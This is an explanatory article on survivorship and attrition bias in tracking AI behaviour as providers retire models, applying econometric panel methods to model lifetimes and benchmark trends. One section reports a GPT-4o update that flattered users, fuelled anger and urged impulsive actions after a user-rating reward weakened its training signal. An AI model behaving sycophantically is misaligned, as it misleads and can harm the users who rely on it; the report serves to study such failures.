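# Survivorship and attrition bias in tracking AI behaviour as models are retired

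## What a trend across changing sets of models measures

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all members of a group from those that remain in it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a study that looks for the causes of success in software startups but includes only companies still in business. Expert founders and venture capital would appear to cause success, because the data leave out the many companies that had both and failed. The related term attrition means the loss of units between measurements from a panel, which is a set of people, firms or other units that researchers measure more than once. A panel is unbalanced if some units are missing from some measurements.

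The units studied in AI research are models, mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Claims that models are becoming more capable, safer or more honest usually rest on comparing the average for models available at an earlier date with the average for those available later. The two sets differ because providers release new models and shut down old ones, often within two years of their release.

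Suppose a tester finds in January that model A misbehaves in 30% of test runs and model B in 10%, an average of 20%. The provider shuts model A down in March. In June the tester repeats the test on model B alone and gets 10%. The average has halved, although model B behaves as it did in January and model A presumably would too if it were still available. If the provider had shut down model B instead, the average would have risen to 30%. The fall from 20% to 10% is entirely a composition effect, meaning the part of a change in an average that comes from which units are in it. The within-model change, the difference between two measurements of the same model, is zero for B and unobserved for A.

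Adding a model also moves the average. If model C, with a rate of 4%, joins model B in June, the average drops to 7%, and again no existing model has changed. The chart now partly reflects a real improvement, since C behaves better than both older models, but the reader has to separate that improvement from the effect of A's departure.

### How models are named, updated and withdrawn

Most of the best-known models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training that largely determine how the model responds) and outsiders send requests to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API). Every request includes an identifier, the name of the model the user wants. The model served under that name can change, whereas a snapshot is a dated version that the provider presents as fixed.

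*Model IDs and versioning*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, shows both. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one snapshot, while the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Newer Claude names carry no date, but each still refers to a single snapshot, and Anthropic releases any updated version under a new name. Google, which develops the Gemini models, also offers aliases and states that a "latest" alias "will get hot-swapped" with every new release. For example, gemini-flash-latest switched to one model in January 2026 and to another in May.

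A model name that looks specific can also be redirected to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, eight weeks after its general release, and began automatically routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. A tracking script that still requests the old name will keep collecting answers, but they will come from the successor. According to Google, a request for a retired model on Google Cloud, a separate platform, typically returns an error. An error is better for researchers because it leaves a visible gap in the data.

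Even a single model snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given name, but updates to the software around them, such as the safety classifiers or the logic that picks each next word, occasionally cause minor differences.

Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the point after which nobody can query it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days between the two for publicly released models. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown" and sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, with an exception for safety and compliance concerns. Users can still query a deprecated model, so the notice period is usually the last chance to test it.

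Retirement is less clear-cut in practice than by definition, because a model can be closed to some users and still available to others. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026 but left it in the API, where two of its snapshots have a shutdown date of January 14, 2027. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models and can set their own retirement dates for them. Google has not deprecated its Gemini 2.5 models but has closed them to anyone who had not actively used them before, so the same model can be in one laboratory's panel and missing from another's. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model as formally retired in January 2026 but still open to paying subscribers, and to API users on request.

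Retiring a model does not normally destroy it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The company could therefore still test old models that outsiders cannot.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can keep a copy that no provider can retire. But many researchers rent access to these models from a hosting company and lose much of that advantage. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models through one commercial host in May and June 2026. The host withdrew four of them on July 15. Someone with a copy of the weights could still run those four, but not on the service that Sarkar measured, and Sarkar could not verify which weights had answered the original requests.

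Published studies often don't record which version of a model they used. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language processing and found that only 14% of mentions of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) gave an exact snapshot. A third of the papers that used closed models from the three largest providers relied on at least one model that had already been shut down. If two papers both report results for "GPT-4", a reader may be unable to tell whether they tested the same version.

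### Three questions that one chart can mix

A line that shows an average score by calendar date invites three different readings:

- how newly released models differ from earlier ones;
- how one model changes after its release;
- what users meet at a given date.

Comparing new releases with old ones requires grouping models into cohorts by release period, whether or not they are still running. In the two-model example, nobody released a model, so the fall from 20% to 10% contains no information about new releases. A chart that plots each model once, at its release date, keeps readers from mistaking such a fall for a change in new releases, provided that all the models took the same test.

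To learn how a model changes after release, a tester has to query the same identifier or snapshot at least twice. An average over a changing set of models cannot replace the second measurement. The falling line in the example is therefore not evidence that providers have been improving their existing models.

The composition effect is a real change, not a bias, if the trend is meant to measure the behaviour users encounter. If the worse-behaved of two models is retired, the people who used it get a different model. OpenAI told customers that when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, existing conversations defaulted to newer models, and custom assistants built on the retired models moved automatically to the closest newer equivalent. These users got a different model without changing any settings.

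An average that counts every model equally is still a poor measure of that experience. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Suppose that model A in the example had the same share and model B had the rest. The retirement would have lowered the rate users encountered from 10.02% to 10%, while the unweighted average fell from 20% to 10%. A share of users is only a rough guide to a share of conversations, since people who keep using an old model may use it heavily. Leaderboards have a similar limitation. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, even though it was "currently unavailable".

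A new model can score lower than its predecessor when both are tested alone but higher when both are tested as users encounter them. Anthropic measured how often two successive models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, the rate fell from 45.7% for Sonnet 5 to 41.4% for Sonnet 5.5. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, it rose from 52.9% to 60.2%. The site begins each conversation with a system prompt, which includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints.

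### What retirement takes away

A tester can still report a model's old score after the model is retired. If the tester's June report lists model A's 30% next to model B's 10%, with both dates, the apparent improvement disappears. As long as the test stays the same, a score from January remains valid evidence about the snapshot that produced it.

The difficulty begins when the instrument changes, meaning anything that produces a score, including the tasks, the prompts, the software around the model, and the judge that grades the answers. Suppose that in June the tester switches to harder tasks, and model B, though unchanged, misbehaves in 20% of runs instead of 10%. Model A scored 30% on the old test and has since been retired. If the new test doubles every model's rate, A would have scored 60%. If it adds ten percentage points to each, A would have scored 40%. Running the new test on A would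 settle the question, but A is no longer available. Attrition therefore does most harm where testers also revise their tests. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement.

Evaluators often revise their benchmarks, and the revisions can change scores substantially. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. A chart that combined the two scales without adjustment would place a model retired with 60 points on the old scale above every current model. The usual remedy is linking, which puts models that took different tests on one scale by using models or tasks the tests have in common. A retired model can provide this link only if someone ran it on the new test while it was still available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)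 reports that after the evaluation group enlarged its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Testers sometimes have to change their methods because of a provider's decisions. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI will shut that model down in the API on January 14, 2027. Many tests have used a temperature of zero as their standard setting, which reduces the randomness of a model's answers. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature parameter, and earlier versions reject any non-default value for the newer Claude models, so an old protocol that sets it to zero cannot run unchanged on those models.

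Sarkar's study shows what a tester can and cannot recover after models are withdrawn. Sarkar asked models to extract the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, and measured how far repeated runs agreed. A later round used different prompts and eleven models, only four of which had been in the original ranking, because half of the original models were no longer available. The four kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.80), but with so few models the result was not statistically significant, and Sarkar drew no conclusion about whether rankings carry over. One large DeepSeek model had earlier failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected the study's 60-second time limit, but by then the host had withdrawn the model, and the cause remains unresolved.

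However, Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so the old answers could be checked for accuracy, which the original ranking had not measured. Saved answers can be regraded, including by a new judge when the old one is retired, but they are of little help when the revision consists of new questions.

### Selection at exit and at entry

How much a changing panel misleads depends on which models leave and which join. Selection at exit means that the models that leave differ systematically from those that stay, sometimes because models are removed based on their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) quotes the removal rule of the Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two models. The Arena may remove a model with more than 3,000 votes if its series has two more recent members "and/or" if more than three providers offer a strictly better model, by Arena score,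 at the same price or less. The second condition removes weak models because of their scores, so the average of the remaining models rises even though no model has improved.

Providers that retire models to free capacity for new ones tend to retire older models. If older models misbehave more or less than newer ones, average misbehaviour among the models still running will shift, even if providers ignore test scores when choosing which models to retire.

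Selection at entry concerns which models a company releases and which of these anyone tests. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Mythos Preview, a research model for defensive cybersecurity, as invitation-only, so most outside testers cannot add it to a panel. Limited staff and time also keep models out of panels. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the group may publish measurements late or "may skip certain releases entirely".

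Keeping every old model online would eliminate selection at exit but not selection at entry, which is also harder to detect. Readers can count the retired models because each has a score and usually a retirement date, but models that nobody tested don't appear in the table.

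## How many models disappear, how fast, and why

Providers retire a typical hosted model about 16 months after its release. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recalculated the lifetimes in a list of 22 retirements at three providers and got a median of 16.45 months. Lifetimes ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The list is small, and some of its dates are for planned retirements. It gives October 16, 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but Google's schedule later gave October 20.

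Lists of completed lifetimes also leave out every model that is still running, which tends to make lifetimes look too short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) corrects for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose three of five models were retired at 10, 14 and 20 months, and the other two are still running at 12 and 30 months. The median lifetime of the retired models is 14 months. Kaplan–Meier instead multiplies the shares of models that survive each retirement: four of five at 10 months, two of three at 14 months and one of two at 20 months. The model aged 12 months is counted at 10 months but not at 14, because nobody knows whether it will reach that age. The product first falls below one half at 20 months, so the estimated median is 20 months.

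The method gave a median life of 16 months for 141 dated snapshots. The median was 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. The overall median is close to that of the list of 22, so leaving out the models still running seems to have had little effect on that list's median, although the two samples differ. A tester who starts with newly released models and repeats a test every year can expect more than half of them to be available for the second round but fewer than half for the third.

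*When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers' reports that model lifetimes have fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. The newer range fits Google and Mistral but is too low for OpenAI and Anthropic. Judging by Anthropic's own dates, its models' lifetimes do appear to have shortened. The three original Claude 3 models, whose names carry dates from February and March 2024, ran for 17, 22 and 25 months. Anthropic has retired all five Claude models dated February to September 2025, each after 12 to 14 months, so the comparison doesn't leave out any longer-lived models from that period. OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, by contrast, will have run for 29 months when OpenAI shuts it down.

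Retirements often come in batches, so a panel can lose a large share of its models in a day. OpenAI scheduled six of its older models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. According to *When the Model Retires*, no earlier deprecation notice had been as large. Sarkar took measurements for a study of prompt structure between May 30 and June 11. By August 17, when Sarkar queried all fifteen open models named in the study, the host had withdrawn ten of them, three on June 16 and seven on July 15. The host's error messages gave the retirement dates, which rules out a temporary outage. The ten included four of the five models that Sarkar had tried only as substitutes.

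The figure of ten out of fifteen comes from one host over one summer, so it is not an estimate of how fast open models disappear in general. On Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish model weights, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that only 95 of 52,227 repositories (0.2%) became inaccessible during the study. Their owners may have just renamed some of those.

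### How long people keep using a model

Most customers abandon a model well before its provider does. Zhang and colleagues followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The typical top-tier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The half-life of a model's share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while in translation the share didn't decline. Large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models by changing one line of code. Because the marketplace was growing so fast, the typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start.

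Scientists change models more slowly, but *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) found that they too are switching faster than before. The study covers 62 models released between 2019 and 2023 and counts the papers that used each model each year, excluding those that only mention it. Time to peak is the model's age when that count is highest. Lifespan is the unbroken period around the peak when the count stays at or above half its maximum. If a model peaks at 100 papers a year and stays at 50 or more from age one to age four, its lifespan is three years.

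Trišović fitted a quadratic curve to each model's yearly counts to smooth out noise, read the model's time to peak and lifespan from the curve, and regressed the logarithms of both on release year. With each later release year, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan was 22% shorter, which compounds to a 63% shorter lifespan over four years. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half.

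Part of this decline may arise because Trišović excludes models whose use is still rising, since they have no observed peak. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 can enter the sample only if it peaked early, whereas a model from 2019 had six years to peak. Few models were still rising, but each 2023 model has only three yearly data points, which a quadratic curve always fits exactly.

The yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27% to 23.5% when Trišović kept only models with at least three years of data, and to 18% when the minimum was four years. Trišović argues that if the fall were only an artefact, it would have shrunk towards zero. The check shows that the youngest models don't produce the whole effect, but the older models in it still had longer records than the newer ones, so differences in record length could explain some of the remaining 18%. Cutting every model's record to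 the same length would be a stricter test.

Nearly all of these models have open weights, so researchers could have kept running them. The study therefore measures when researchers stop choosing a model, rather than when they lose access to it.

### Papers about models that no longer run

Researchers who use closed models can lose access to them before their results are published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named models and looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

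In 256 mentions, or 2.9%, the provider had retired the model before the paper was published. That figure is low partly because the most popular models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were still running. Among mentions of models that providers have since retired, 28.5% came from papers published after the retirement. A third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement.

The 42% share of papers counted as at risk will rise. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected shutdown dates in July 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none, so the roughly 1,400 papers using them were not counted as at risk. OpenAI announced a date in October. Adding all of those papers would bring the share to 58%. That is an upper limit for these two models, because papers from before January 2025 fall outside the two-year window.

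### Cost, age and disuse

Providers mostly cite cost and low demand when they retire models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI removed o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in the summer of 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* describe them as older models with limited usage. The sales data fit these explanations. Models are a median of eleven months old when their developers announce their retirement, and by then their revenue share has fallen to about a fortieth of its peak.

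A provider that retires unpopular models is still selecting on capability, at least indirectly. Customers leave mainly for newer and more capable rivals, so the models that lose customers tend to be those that new releases outscore. An average of capability scores across running models will therefore tend to lose its lowest scores, as it does more directly under the Arena's rule for removing outscored models. Honesty and safety are less closely tied to demand, so these retirements will affect their averages mainly by removing older models.

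In a small panel, withdrawing models for reasons unrelated to their behaviour can change the average a lot. Nothing in Sarkar's audit suggests that the host chose which models to withdraw by how consistently they answered, but the four ranked models it withdrew included the two most consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average consistency score was 0.74 for all eight models and 0.66 for the four that remained. Someone comparing only these averages would conclude that the host's models had become less consistent.

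### Exits related to behaviour

Some models are withdrawn because of how they behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

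This version was in use for about five days, and the name users saw, GPT-4o, didn't change when the version was introduced or removed. Anyone who tested ChatGPT in March and again in May would have missed it. It also doesn't appear in lists of retirements, which record when a provider withdraws a named model. The shortest-lived model in Ku and Siddiqui's list lasted almost four months. Such lists undercount versions removed because of their behaviour, since a provider can withdraw a faulty update within days without retiring the named model.

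GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT in February 2026 had mixed causes. OpenAI said publicly that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative support users had asked for. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, cites people briefed on the decision as saying that officials said internally that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. A victims' support group told the newspaper that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would feature in many cases even if it were no worse than the alternatives.

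User attachment kept GPT-4o available for longer. OpenAI first removed the model on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying users after protests. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its conversational style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

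Wu's figures come from people posting under the campaign's hashtag, so they show why supporters wanted GPT-4o, not how many users agreed. But the campaign's effect on the panel doesn't depend on how typical its members were. OpenAI confirms that it brought the model back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its style and warmth. GPT-4o then remained in ChatGPT until six months after its first removal. Its warmth is hard to separate from the sycophancy that critics objected to, so the same trait probably helped to delay its retirement and later to cause it. An average sycophancy score for the models in ChatGPT would probably have been higher during those six months because GPT-4o was still among them.

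### What the dates leave unknown

Retirement dates are good evidence of how many models are retired and when. None of these records combines the dates with measurements of honesty or safety across many models, so we cannot tell from them whether worse-behaved models are retired sooner than others of the same age. GPT-4o is a single case, and its behaviour seems to have been a reason both for retiring it and for keeping it.

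The dates also can't tell us how a retired model would have answered a question that no tester asked in time, and its successor is a poor substitute. Groq, a hosting company, recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B, and Ku and Siddiqui compared existing answers from the two models on the same 50 approve-or-decline cases. The decision differed in 19 cases, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because the replacement had a higher output length limit and an explicit reasoning setting.

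An older snapshot of the same model may not be an adequate substitute either. The last dated GPT-4o snapshot in the API is from November 2024. According to Wu, OpenAI never published a dated snapshot of the later versions that ran in ChatGPT, and in February 2026 it removed the alias that had given developers access to them. Researchers can therefore still query an older GPT-4o, but they can't query the version that many of the protesters were trying to save.

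The studies of retirement and disuse themselves relied on models that will be retired. Trišović sorted citations with GPT-4.1 mini, Wolfrath and colleagues extracted model names with a GPT-4o snapshot, and Wu classified posts with GPT-4o mini. OpenAI will shut down all three in its API in January 2027, although Wolfrath and colleagues used theirs through Microsoft's Azure service, where the date may differ. Anyone who later extends these records will probably need a different model.

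## What econometrics says about panels that lose members

Economists studied panels that lose members long before language models existed, because households drop out of surveys and investment funds close. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey, began following a sample of families in 1968. By 1981, 40% of the original sample had left, as Kniesner and Ziliak (1996) note in *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998), in *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, put the loss at about half by 1989. A panel of newly released AI models loses about half its members in about 16 months.

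### The panel equation

A simple model of such a panel treats each score as a sum:

y_it = a_i + d_t + e_it

- y_it is the score of model i in test round t, such as the percentage of runs in which it misbehaves.
- a_i is the model's own lasting level, which is the same in every round.
- d_t is a shift that affects all models equally in round t, for example because a new judge is stricter.
- e_it is whatever is left over, including luck in the particular answers a model gives and changes that affect that model alone.

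A separate indicator, s_it, equals 1 if the tester can measure model i in round t and 0 if not. In *Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models*, Verbeek and Nijman (1992) work out when missing units cause bias, using a similar equation that also includes measured characteristics of each unit.

Suppose that in January four models misbehave in 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of runs, an average of 35%. By June the provider has retired all of them except the model at 20%, so the average for the models present is now 20%. d_t and e_it haven't changed, and the average fell only because the models with higher lasting rates, a_i, were retired. An average over the models present is biased in this way whenever s_it depends on a_i.

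Comparing the surviving model with itself gives the right answer, a change of zero. Subtracting its January score from its June score cancels a_i:

y_i2 − y_i1 = (d_2 − d_1) + (e_i2 − e_i1)

Economists call this the fixed-effects method. With more than two rounds, they usually subtract each unit's average over the rounds in which it was present from each of its scores. If a stricter judge had added five points to every model's rate in June, the survivor would have gone from 20% to 25%, and the method would have correctly estimated a five-point shift. The plain average would have fallen from 35% to 25%, which would have looked like an improvement.

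The method shows what happens to existing models. It can't show by itself whether new releases behave better than old ones, because the subtraction removes a_i, which contains that difference. But once the tester has used the method to find that the new judge adds five points, they can subtract five from a new model's June score and compare the result with the January scores.

That adjustment adds the same number of points to every model's rate if the equation is applied to percentages, but multiplies every rate by the same factor if it is applied to the logarithms of the rates. These are the two possibilities in the earlier example of a harder test. Model B's two scores fit both equally well, so the tester can't choose between them without at least one more model that has taken both tests and has a different rate.

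### When comparing a model with itself fails

The fixed-effects method fails if exit depends on e_it, the part of the score that belongs to one model in one round. Suppose that four models all misbehave in 20% of runs and their providers then update them under the same names. Two of the updates raise the rate to 30% and two lower it to 10%, so the average stays at 20%. If the providers withdraw the two worse versions before the June test, the tester will see only models that went from 20% to 10%. Each comparison is accurate, but the average improvement of ten points appears only because the worse versions are missing. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o dropped out of the record in much the same way when the company withdrew it after about five days.

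Bad luck in an earlier round can push the result in the opposite direction. For example, two models might both have a true rate of 20%, but one happens to score 25% in January and the other 15%. If the model that scored 25% is removed for its low rank, the remaining one will probably score close to 20% in June and appear to have got worse. The removed model's last score also makes it look worse than it was. Longer tests reduce this problem, since luck moves a measured rate of 20% by about four points in 100 independent runs but by only 1.3 points in 1,000.

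In Verbeek and Nijman's more exact statement, the method works if a unit's pattern of presence doesn't predict how its e_it in a given round differs from its average e_it over the rounds observed. Exit can therefore depend on a_i without harm. It can even depend on e_it if the resulting selection shifts e_it equally in every round, since the subtraction removes that shift too.

Their simulations show how large the bias can otherwise be. They estimated the effect of one measured characteristic on an outcome over three rounds, in a population where shocks to the outcome were strongly correlated with shocks to presence. In one such case, fixed effects applied to complete histories underestimated the true effect by 90%. Random effects, which also uses differences between units, was off by 115% when applied to all available observations, enough to reverse the sign. Complete histories usually gave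 less biased results than all available observations. This favours matched comparisons, though the simulations modelled a particular exit process.

### How large the bias has been in practice

Mutual funds are the best-known case of exit related to performance, because funds with poor returns tend to close or merge into others. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked all funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they calculated its return from the terms of the merger instead of dropping the fund from the data. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, summarises their estimate of the bias as between zero and two percentage points a year, depending on how performance is measured, and cites two other studies that put it at 0.8 and 1.4 points.

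Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in a later article also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 American funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had closed by the end. The closed funds had earned about four percentage points a year less than the survivors. Survivorship bias was 0.07 points a year in one-year samples and about one point a year in samples longer than 15 years.

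The annual bias grows with the length of the sample because of how funds close. The evidence suggests that funds close after several poor years together, so each year's return affects several later decisions about whether to close the fund. In a longer sample, a larger share of the years have been through all of those decisions. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, each year's returns would go through only one round of selection, and the annual bias would be the same however long the sample was. A chart of past scores that includes only AI models still online could have the same problem if providers retire models after a run of poor results.

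In a simple average, survivorship bias equals the share of units that left multiplied by the gap between survivors and leavers. The 0.08 fall in Sarkar's ranking, for example, is half of a 0.16 gap because half the models left. Mutual funds disappeared at an average rate of 3.6% a year, whereas more than half of AI models disappear within two years of release. A gap that would hardly matter in fund data can therefore considerably distort an average of AI models.

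Economists have also found cases where exits were related to the outcome but correcting for them changed little. Hausman and Wise (1979), in *Attrition Bias in Experimental and Panel Data*, examined an experiment in Gary, Indiana, that tested the effect of guaranteeing families a minimum income. High earners received no payments under the plan, so they had less reason to stay in the experiment. If they left the treatment group but not the control group, the participants remaining in the treatment group would earn less on average, and the plan would seem to discourage work more than it did.

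However, Kniesner and Ziliak report that the estimated effect of the payments did not change after Hausman and Wise modelled attrition carefully. In a later chapter of *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation*, Hausman and Wise (1985) say their earlier research suggested that controlling for participants' other characteristics reduces the effect of attrition. AI testers can also control for a model's characteristics if they record its size, release date and provider before it is retired.

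Kniesner and Ziliak similarly found that attrition made little difference to their estimates for men's working hours in the income survey, because the fixed effects absorbed it. The choice of wage measure and of the variables used to isolate the effect of wages mattered much more. Heavy attrition is therefore a reason to check a trend, but not proof that the trend is wrong.

### Three kinds of missing data

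Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. The usual terms go back to the work of Donald Rubin in the 1970s and are easy to misread:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance is unrelated to any score, observed or missing. An example would be a host that draws lots to decide which models to drop.
- Data are missing at random if the chance may depend on what the tester has recorded, such as release dates and earlier scores, but not on the missing score once the tester takes those records into account. A provider that always retires its oldest models would fit, provided that models of the same age are equally likely to go.
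- Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing score after the tester has taken all the records into account. The faulty GPT-4o update fits this description, because OpenAI withdrew it for behaviour that no standard test had measured.

Fixed effects can handle some data that are missing not at random. Suppose a provider retires models with a strong, lasting tendency to flatter users, which testers' short, noisy tests have only partly captured. The test records then don't fully explain the exits, but comparing each remaining model with itself over time still works because the tendency is part of a_i, which the comparison cancels out.

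A tester can't tell from the scores alone which class applies. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) makes the general point that the observed panel alone can never show whether attrition causes bias. The scores needed to settle the question are missing, so any remedy needs either an assumption about them or additional data.

### Testing whether exits matter

Verbeek and Nijman proposed tests that don't require a theory of why units leave. One kind compares two estimates of the same quantity, one from units with complete histories and one from all available observations. If selection causes no bias, the two should differ only by chance. The fixed-effects version needs at least three rounds, because with only two, a unit seen once contributes nothing to a within-unit comparison and both estimates are identical.

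Another kind of check adds to the equation a variable that should have no effect if exits don't bias the estimates, such as the number of rounds each unit took part in. If units that stayed longer have systematically different outcomes, exit is probably related to the outcome. These checks are easy to run but can miss serious bias. When presence depended on shocks that varied from round to round, adding the number of rounds detected almost nothing. Comparing two estimates also fails if both are wrong by the same amount.

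Small panels make detection harder still. In one simulated case, the best simple comparison of two estimates detected the bias 77% of the time with 500 units and 97% of the time with 1,000, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Applying the same formula to 33 models, the number on METR's list, gives a detection rate of about 11%. This is only a rough guide because the formula is an approximation for large samples. Still, a finding of "no significant attrition bias" in a panel of that size would be very weak evidence that the bias is absent.

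Sarkar's ranking, which lost four of its eight models, is an extreme case. The simplest check is to compare the original scores of the four withdrawn models with those of the four that stayed. There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, so even if the host had withdrawn the four most consistent models, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 2 in 70, or about 3%. A selection rule that merely favoured consistent models would usually go undetected. Economists also have no agreed test for attrition bias, according to Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra's review of field experiments.

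### Modelling the exits

If exits cause bias, a researcher can try to model them. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s. The researcher first estimates each unit's probability of being present from measured characteristics, then uses that probability to calculate the average error to expect among units that stayed. Adding this average to the main equation as a variable removes the bias, provided that the model of exits is right.

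The added variable is φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the unit's predicted tendency to stay, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The ratio is close to zero for a unit that was almost certain to stay and large for one that was unlikely to stay but did. Jeffrey Wooldridge's 1995 version for panels estimates the presence equation separately for each round.

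The standard version of Heckman's method assumes that the unexplained parts of the score and of the exit decision follow a joint normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable that affects whether a unit stays but has no direct effect on its score. Such a variable is hard to find for AI models. Running costs affect retirement, but they also reflect a model's size, which may affect its behaviour. The expiry date of a hosting contract, if set years earlier, would be better, but outsiders rarely know those dates. Carhart and colleagues tried the method on mutual funds and warned that misspecification may be a serious concern, even though they had data on more than 2,000 funds.

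Correcting for attrition can also change a study's conclusion. Foster and Fang (2004), in *Alternative methods for handling attrition*, reanalysed an evaluation of Fast Track, a programme to prevent behaviour problems in children. Two methods that assume data are missing at random gave results close to those from simply dropping incomplete cases. Under a model that allowed for selective dropout, highly aggressive boys appeared to have accumulated in the treatment group, which would have made the programme look less effective than it was. This model raised the estimated effect for boys and lowered it for girls. The observed data alone could not show which assumption about dropout was right.

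### Weighting the models that remain

Inverse-probability weighting gives extra weight to the remaining units that resemble those that left. Suppose a panel begins with six old models that misbehave in 30% of runs and four new ones that misbehave in 10%, an average of 22%. By June, three of the old models have gone, and the unweighted average of the remaining seven is 18.6%. Since an old model had a one-in-two chance of staying, each remaining old model gets a weight of two, to represent itself and one that left. The new models all stayed, so each keeps a weight of one. The weighted average is (6 × 30% + 4 × 10%) / 10, which is 22% again.

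Weighting assumes that, within each group, the models that left the panel would have scored like those that stayed. In the terms of Fitzgerald and colleagues, it can correct selection on observables (characteristics in the data) but not selection on unobservables. A tester can make the assumption more plausible by grouping models by earlier scores as well as age, but in a panel of 20 or 30 models the groups soon become tiny.

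Every group must also have some chance of staying in the panel. If the provider retires all six old models, their probability of being present is zero, so the weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. No weighting of the four new models can show how the old ones would have behaved on a later test. This isn't rare in AI. For example, none of the Claude models dated from February to September 2025 remain to be weighted.

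A tester can get an estimate by using broader groups, for instance by letting current Claude models stand in for retired ones. But this assumes that old and new Claude models behave alike, which is usually what the study is meant to test.

### Bringing in new members

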